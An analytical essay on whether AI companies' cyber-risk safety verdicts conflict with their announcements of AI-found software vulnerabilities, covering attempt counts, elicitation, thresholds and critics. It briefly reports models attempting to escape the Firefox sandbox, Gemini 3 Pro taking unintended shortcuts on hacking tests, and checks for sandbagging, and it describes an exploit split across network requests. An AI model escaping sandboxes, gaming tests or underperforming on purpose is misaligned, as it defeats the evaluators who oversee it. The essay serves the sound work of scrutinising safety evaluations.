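These replications mostly concern finding flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that both AISLE and Vidoc leave open the possibility that Mythos Preview was better at building exploits. For example, the attack on the FreeBSD flaw needed more than 1,000 bytes of data, but the overflow had room for only about 304, so Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 network requests. When Fort described this constraint to the smaller models, none proposed that approach. Several suggested other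 solutions that looked plausible, but Fort did not test them.

### Why a count can be too high or too low

Critics often object that companies announce hundreds of flaws and describe only a few. Anthropic replies that details would help attackers until users have installed a fix. Its policy follows the industry convention of withholding details for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. In April, more than 99 percent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Some maintainers later asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up with the reports.

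Carlini and colleagues tried to make their claims about undisclosed vulnerabilities checkable by publishing hashes of some reports and exploits. Anyone with a document can calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the contents. When Anthropic releases a document, readers can confirm that it has not changed since April. Until then, they cannot use the hash to judge whether the flaw is real or serious. Hashes also don't prevent selective reporting, because a company can publish hashes of its best results and leave out the searches that failed.

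A showcase can make a model look too capable, mainly because the company chooses which searches to publicize and its engineers may have steered the model towards the flaw. The severity ratings may also be the model's own. Readers may therefore overestimate how reliably the model finds serious flaws, or how well it would work for someone with less skill.

A count can also understate what models can do. The public total leaves out flaws that companies have found but not yet disclosed, and Anthropic calls disclosed vulnerabilities a "lagging indicator" of models' abilities. A well-defended target also lowers the count. For example, Mozilla's logs recorded many attempts by models to escape the Firefox sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign had closed. If safeguards make a model refuse the work, as happened with the newer rival models in Google's tests, a low score reflects the refusal rather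 than the model's skill.

A count of bugs found most seriously underestimates models' skill at exploitation, because defenders usually have little need to build an exploit. Mozilla prefers to spend the time finding and fixing more bugs, so its count doesn't measure how well the models can exploit them. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* compares results on ExploitBench, the V8 test that OpenAI later used for Astra. Mythos Preview took full control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases, while GPT-5.5, which did about as well on many general hacking tests, did so in one or two. A count of bugs found could have missed that difference.

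## When does a found vulnerability contradict a verdict?

When a company confirms that its AI found a new flaw, readers know that the system can do this at least once, with whatever help it had. That one success can refute a claim that the model cannot find new flaws. Failed tests can only make such a claim more likely, because the model may have needed only one more attempt, more time or a better tool.

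Safety teams seldom claim that a model simply cannot do something, though. Whether a discovery contradicts their verdict depends on what they claim instead.

| What the safety team claims | What one confirmed discovery does to the claim |
|---|---|
| The model cannot find new flaws | Refutes it |
| The model solved none of our challenges | Leaves it true, but suggests that the challenges missed an ability |
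| The model cannot do this reliably, or without human help | Little, unless the developer also reports a success rate and how much people helped |
| The model would not add severe harm | Little, without an estimate of how many more attacks would follow and how much damage they would do |

In 2025, OpenAI's verdicts were mostly about reliability and automation, while Google's shifted to harm. A discovery can be evidence against such a verdict without contradicting it, and that evidence is weaker the more often models below the threshold make similar discoveries.

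Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance that a model is over the threshold at 10 percent. If 90 percent of models over the threshold would find flaws like the ones announced, and 60 percent of models under it would too, the announcement should raise the reader's estimate only to 14 percent. If the company instead announces a working exploit against a hardened browser, which 80 percent of models over the threshold could build but only 5 percent of those under it could, the estimate should rise from 10 percent to 64 percent.

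### How one ability can produce a weak score and a long list of bugs

If a model has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the expected number of successes is 0.01 × n.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success | Expected number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 75 | 53% | 0.75 |
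| 200 | 87% | 2 |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 50 |

Suppose a model succeeds in about 1% of its attempts. A safety team that gives it 10 tries at a challenge will probably record a failure, while a security team that runs it 5,000 times on different parts of a large program can announce about 50 flaws. Both teams would be reporting accurately on the same ability.

The number of attempts a model gets at each task varies between tests. OpenAI gave GPT-5 30 attempts at each scenario in its cyber range. Google gave its Gemini 2.0 models between 10 and 30 attempts at each challenge, Gemini 2.5 Pro 100, and Gemini 3 Pro 75. Google said it raised the number for newer models to better measure performance on tasks where they rarely succeed, and warned that the scores of different models are therefore not strictly comparable.

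Assuming that tries are independent overstates the model's chance of finding a particular flaw, because a model that misreads a piece of code once will often misread it again. Suppose the model has a 2 percent chance per try of spotting half of all flaws and no chance of spotting the rest, which still averages 1 percent. With 200 tries at one randomly chosen flaw, it succeeds about 49 percent of the time instead of 87 percent, because extra tries don't help with a flaw it cannot spot. But 5,000 tries spread over many flaws still produce 50 successes on average. Repeated mistakes therefore widen the gap between a test and a showcase.

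The consequences of a failed try also matter. Suppose each try has a 1 percent chance of success. Someone searching published code at $20 a try, about what Anthropic paid per run in its search of OpenBSD, would spend an average of $2,000 per find. On a live network, suppose each failed try also carries a 10 percent chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then only 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9 percent, even with unlimited tries. Running a model for longer therefore helps people who search for flaws offline much more than people who attack a well-watched network.

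Enough failures are good evidence. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of Google's 13 simulated attacks. If Google allowed 75 attempts at each, the model failed 975 times in a row. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on every attempt would do that about once in 18,000 cases, so luck is a poor explanation for the score. Failure on a single scenario is less conclusive, because a model with a 4 percent chance per attempt would still fail all 75 about one time in 20. If the model inside Big Sleep was about as capable as Gemini 3 Pro, it found flaws mainly because finding a flaw is a different task from completing an attack, and only partly because Google ran it more often.

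Testers can avoid some of this confusion by publishing success rates. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated intrusion into a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. Under Google's rule, that would count simply as "solved", but the rate also shows that the model failed most attempts. With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with any true success rate from about 3 to 56 percent.

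### The case that both statements are true

People who see no conflict can point to differences in what the two teams studied, most importantly the step of the attack. Irregular, the firm that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, described cases where the model identified the right approach but didn't take it, either because it rated the approach unlikely to work or because it tried simpler ideas instead. Irregular concluded that GPT-5 was capable of sophisticated work "but not reliably". Such a model could be useful in Aardvark, where a separate stage tests each suspected vulnerability and people review the results, but it would make a poor attacker because an attacker has to act on the right idea at every stage.

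The system that finds a vulnerability may also differ from the one the developer tested for its verdict. A single run of XBOW's hacking agent with GPT-5 found 70 percent of the vulnerabilities that the agent's previous version had found, while a single run of the previous version found only 23 percent of those the GPT-5 version had found. De Moor and Ziegler, who reported these results, wrote that they were "not disputing" OpenAI's own assessment, because OpenAI had tested the model without a platform like XBOW's. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber differs even more from the models in Google's verdicts. Google DeepMind (2026) trained it to find vulnerabilities, tested it without safety guardrails, and let CodeMender call it up to five times for one report.

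This argument explains why the scores differ, but it is a weak defence of a verdict, because both companies' verdicts are meant to cover what a model can do with good tools. Google assesses the risk of cyberattacks by asking how much a model could cut costs "if integrated into an AI system". OpenAI wrote in its framework that its tests measure "the full extent of model capabilities" before release. A safety team can be expected to know about a harness that its own colleagues have already built and announced, even if it can't anticipate every harness an outside company might build.

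Lastly, a showcase establishes that a single event happened, while Google's verdict concerns how much a model would help attackers overall. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it had moved towards assessing additional real-world harm, rather than "primarily focusing on model capability in isolation". Finding a flaw in WebKit is a good example of capability in isolation.

This is probably the best of the three arguments for Google, but Google could use the same reasoning to explain away almost any discovery. If a list of flaws never counts against a verdict about average harm, the company needs to explain what evidence would.

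### Critics of the evaluation reports

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, made this complaint about all three companies in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argued that they published test scores and then asserted that their models were safe, usually without explaining how the scores supported the assertion or which scores would have changed their minds.

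Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI ruled out dangerous hacking ability partly because its models did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. But its Deep Research agent had solved 70 percent of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would count as sufficient. Anthropic had called its network challenges key indicators of catastrophic risk, yet for one group of them it reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Stein-Perlman was less critical of Google. He thought its scores were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous, although Google had not published its thresholds either.

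Google's later results strengthened Stein-Perlman's point. In an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), he wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had apparently crossed the alert threshold by solving 4 of the 12 hard challenges. Google thought a revised model might reach the CCL within months. That November, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 and received the same verdict. Nobody outside Google could have known in the spring that a score that high could leave the verdict unchanged.

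In *Gemini 3* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google had responded to a near-perfect score on the old test by citing a poor score on a new test that it did not show. Google had also treated the unintended shortcuts Gemini 3 Pro used to solve two challenges as a possible reason not to count those solutions. Mowshowitz thought this missed their significance, because he found a model that gets around a hacking test more worrying than one that solves it as intended. From these results and Anthropic's recent reports of real attacks carried out with AI, he concluded that Gemini 3 probably gave attackers substantial help and that Google was playing this down.

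Mowshowitz nevertheless saw no "frontier safety problem" with the model and did not think Google had been wrong to release it. His position is consistent, because a report can give poor reasons for a correct conclusion, and a reader may accept the conclusion on other evidence, such as how earlier models of similar strength turned out. Critics of the reports have mostly shown that outsiders cannot check the verdicts, without showing that the verdicts were false.

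Mowshowitz later made a more general point about easy tests, writing of Claude Opus 4.6 that if a model aces every test for some property, "either you should presume property [X] or you needed better tests". Google had built a harder test before the old one became too easy, whereas Anthropic relied on judgement after reporting that Opus 4.6 had saturated the company's cyber tests.

### Could a security team know more than a safety team?

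Stein-Perlman's second complaint was that companies fail to bring out their models' full abilities. His most striking example was Meta, which concluded from low scores on CyberSecEval 2 that language models were unlikely to disrupt hacking. Other researchers then raised one of the scores from 5 to 100 percent, and his description of their work fits Google Project Zero's Naptime. If he meant Naptime, the clearest case of a security team getting more out of a model than a safety test did involves Google's team and Meta's tests.

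Scoring rules alone can change a test score substantially. According to Stein-Perlman, Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

Something similar could happen between two teams in one company. A security team may spend a year refining one harness, while a safety team has to cover several kinds of danger before each release. The security team could then end up with the better measurement even if everyone acts in good faith. No company has published a direct comparison of its safety and security teams testing the same model on the same task, so the size of any gap is unknown.

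It is also unclear what happens when the two teams' evidence conflicts. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Google's framework does not specify who can block a release or how the company resolves disagreements between internal teams. Outside experts may take part "as needed", but Google has not said when they would be needed or what they could see. Google may have a good way for its security engineers to object to a verdict, but the framework does not describe one.

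Outside testing does not fully solve this. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined published evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, including the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. If outside testers report that a model's abilities are limited, readers still need to know whether the testers had the same time, tools and unrestricted access to the model that a security team would have had.

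### Leaving out the ability, or changing the threshold

A test can also miss an ability that its designers left out. Google's challenges for Gemini 3 Pro did not require the model to find an unknown flaw in real software, which Big Sleep had been doing. This is a more serious criticism than weak elicitation, because better elicitation cannot reveal an ability that the test does not measure.

Testers can fix the omission by having models look for vulnerabilities in real systems. For its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, Irregular used real software and hardware with no planted flaws or planned route to an exploit. Failures on such a test are hard to interpret, but a success is as good evidence of capability as a discovery in a showcase. A safety report that includes these tests contains its own discoveries, so readers don't have to compare it with an announcement about a different system.

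The dates give some support to the suspicion that companies moved their thresholds as scores rose. Google removed the tenfold cost reduction from its framework two months before it reported Gemini 3 Pro's score of 11 out of 12. In December 2025, OpenAI reported a rise from 27 to 76 percent on its capture-the-flag tests, and in the same announcement it described its High threshold more narrowly than in its framework.

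But no cyber verdict seems to have depended on the new wordings. Gemini 3 Pro would probably have stayed below Google's old level too, since better bug-finding alone could hardly have met it. OpenAI narrowed its description of High and, less than two months later, began treating a model as High without definite evidence that it qualified. A company trying to avoid the label would not have done that. The greater harm is that the rewording made it harder for outsiders to compare one year's verdict with the next.

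### How the companies answer

Google's main answer is the safety margin behind its "cannot rule out" label. Test scores give only a lower bound on what a model can do, as OpenAI acknowledged for GPT-5, but a verdict that a model is below a threshold is a claim about an upper bound. The verdict therefore needs support beyond the test scores, and a margin can provide it. But Google does not publish the size of its margin, so readers cannot tell whether it would cover an improvement like XBOW's.

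Google has also answered some of the complaints about elicitation. Stein-Perlman had heard that it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro at least 10 attempts at each challenge, and objected that its model card did not mention the number or describe the tools. He also noted that the model had no internet access. In its November report, Google lists 100 attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it may not have used that many in the spring, and says that Gemini 3 Pro could search the web. Google's testers also sampled records of the model's attempts and looked for 12 kinds of failure that might have lowered the score unfairly, such as broken tools. They ran automated checks for sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose to avoid looking dangerous, and found none.

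Developers can also apply safeguards early, so that a mistaken verdict does less damage. Google kept cyber safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro because of the alert, and judged that they substantially reduced the risk. The safeguards still let the model answer general questions about attacks if the answer named no specific target and gave information that was easy to find. Mowshowitz objected that Google described its tests of these safeguards without publishing the results.

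OpenAI went further with Astra. On 7 August 2026, more than three weeks before it settled on its verdict, OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and set up monitoring of all its work as an agent, including during training. OpenAI could take these precautions before deciding what the doubtful evidence proved.

Early safeguards make a wrong verdict less dangerous, but the verdict is still wrong. Safeguards such as refusals and account monitoring stop people from misusing a company's own product, but they do nothing if someone steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere, which is why a High verdict at OpenAI also brings stricter security requirements.

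### The view that the showcases were oversold

Some sceptics think the verdicts were right and the announcements were misleading. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Anthropic published claims about an unreleased model to build excitement before selling shares to the public. Withholding a model also makes it harder for others to test the company's claims.

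The sceptics have good evidence about individual announcements. Several companies published lists of flaws without showing that anyone could exploit them, and others relied on the model's own severity ratings. OpenAI's *Codex Security* (2026) similarly complains that most AI security tools "simply flag low-impact findings and false positives". OpenAI was referring to its competitors, but it did not publish its own tool's false positive rate. Irregular judged that GPT-5 fell short of being a dependable tool for attackers, which also supports the August 2025 verdict more than it supports the excitement around Aardvark.

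Overselling, however, is a poor general explanation. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox bugs that Mythos Preview had found while the model was unavailable to the public, and Linux kernel maintainers said that most of the AI-assisted reports they received were now correct. Neither had shares to sell, so neither had that reason to exaggerate. Exaggeration would also be a strange explanation for OpenAI's use of newly found zero-days in September 2026 as evidence for a verdict that required it to restrict its own product.

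A safety verdict can be wrong even when the company has exaggerated its discoveries. If a company overstates the importance of 500 flaws and its safety team tests the model on exercises that are too easy, both its claim about the flaws and its safety verdict are unreliable. The sceptics' view fits 2024 and most of 2025 fairly well, when the public evidence was mostly about finding flaws, but it fits 2026 badly because companies and outside testers were by then also documenting working exploits.

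### Five questions for any pair of statements

A reader can check most pairs of statements by asking five questions:

1. Did the same model produce both results?
2. Did it have the same harness?
3. Did both teams study the same step of an attack?
4. Do the results come from the same period?
5. Does the text of the threshold name what the showcase demonstrated?

If all five answers are yes, the statements contradict each other and the company has to withdraw one of them. How far a "no" excuses the mismatch depends on the question. It usually excuses the company if the statements involve different steps or the threshold is about something else. A different harness is no excuse if the company already had the one used for the discovery when it gave its verdict.

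When the discovery and the verdict concern different models, it matters which model is older. A newer, stronger model can presumably find the flaws that an older, weaker one found, so the older model's discovery is still evidence about the newer model. But a newer model's discovery shows nothing about an older one.

The table applies the questions to one pair from each company.

| | Google: WebKit flaws and Gemini 3 Pro | Anthropic: 500 flaws and Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI: Aardvark and GPT-5 |
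|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Unknown | Yes | Probably |
| Same harness | No | Similar | No |
| Same step | No | Partly | Partly |
| Same period | Nearly | Yes | Nearly |
| Named in the threshold | No | No threshold | Partly |

Google's discovery and verdict don't contradict each other. Big Sleep found flaws, whereas Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on exploits for known flaws and on whole attacks, and the threshold mentions only uplift and harm. Apple published its credits in the same month as Google's verdict, but Big Sleep must have found the flaws earlier, quite possibly with an older model. An older model would make the discovery more relevant to Gemini 3 Pro, for the reason just given. Google could remove the uncertainty by naming the model Big Sleep used.

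Anthropic's pair matches best on the first four questions. The company used one model, announced the flaws and released the model on the same day, and gave it fairly ordinary tools in both settings. The tests covered simple exercises, exploitation and the reproduction of known flaws, but not the discovery of new ones. But Anthropic accepted the discoveries as evidence in its system card, and it had no threshold that they could cross. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* (2026), a critical analysis of that card, describes Anthropic's handling of cyber risk as "discretionary rather than threshold-triggered". The discoveries therefore don't contradict the company's judgement that its safeguards were adequate, though readers can still disagree with that judgement.

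OpenAI's discoveries and verdict come closest to a contradiction. OpenAI named GPT-5 as the model behind Aardvark, but the agent had been running for "several months" by October and GPT-5 came out only in August, so an earlier model may have found some of the ten flaws with CVE numbers. The High threshold includes automated discovery but also requires exploitation. Aardvark only tried to trigger each flaw in a sandbox, which can mean no more than causing a crash, although OpenAI described this stage as confirming "exploitability". The verdict is defensible because the threshold requires exploitation, and OpenAI would have had a much harder time defending it if Aardvark had been building exploits automatically.

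GPT-5.6-Cyber's discoveries are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's verdict, because the Critical threshold names zero-day exploits. The discoveries don't contradict the verdict only because the threshold also includes the words "many" and "without human intervention".
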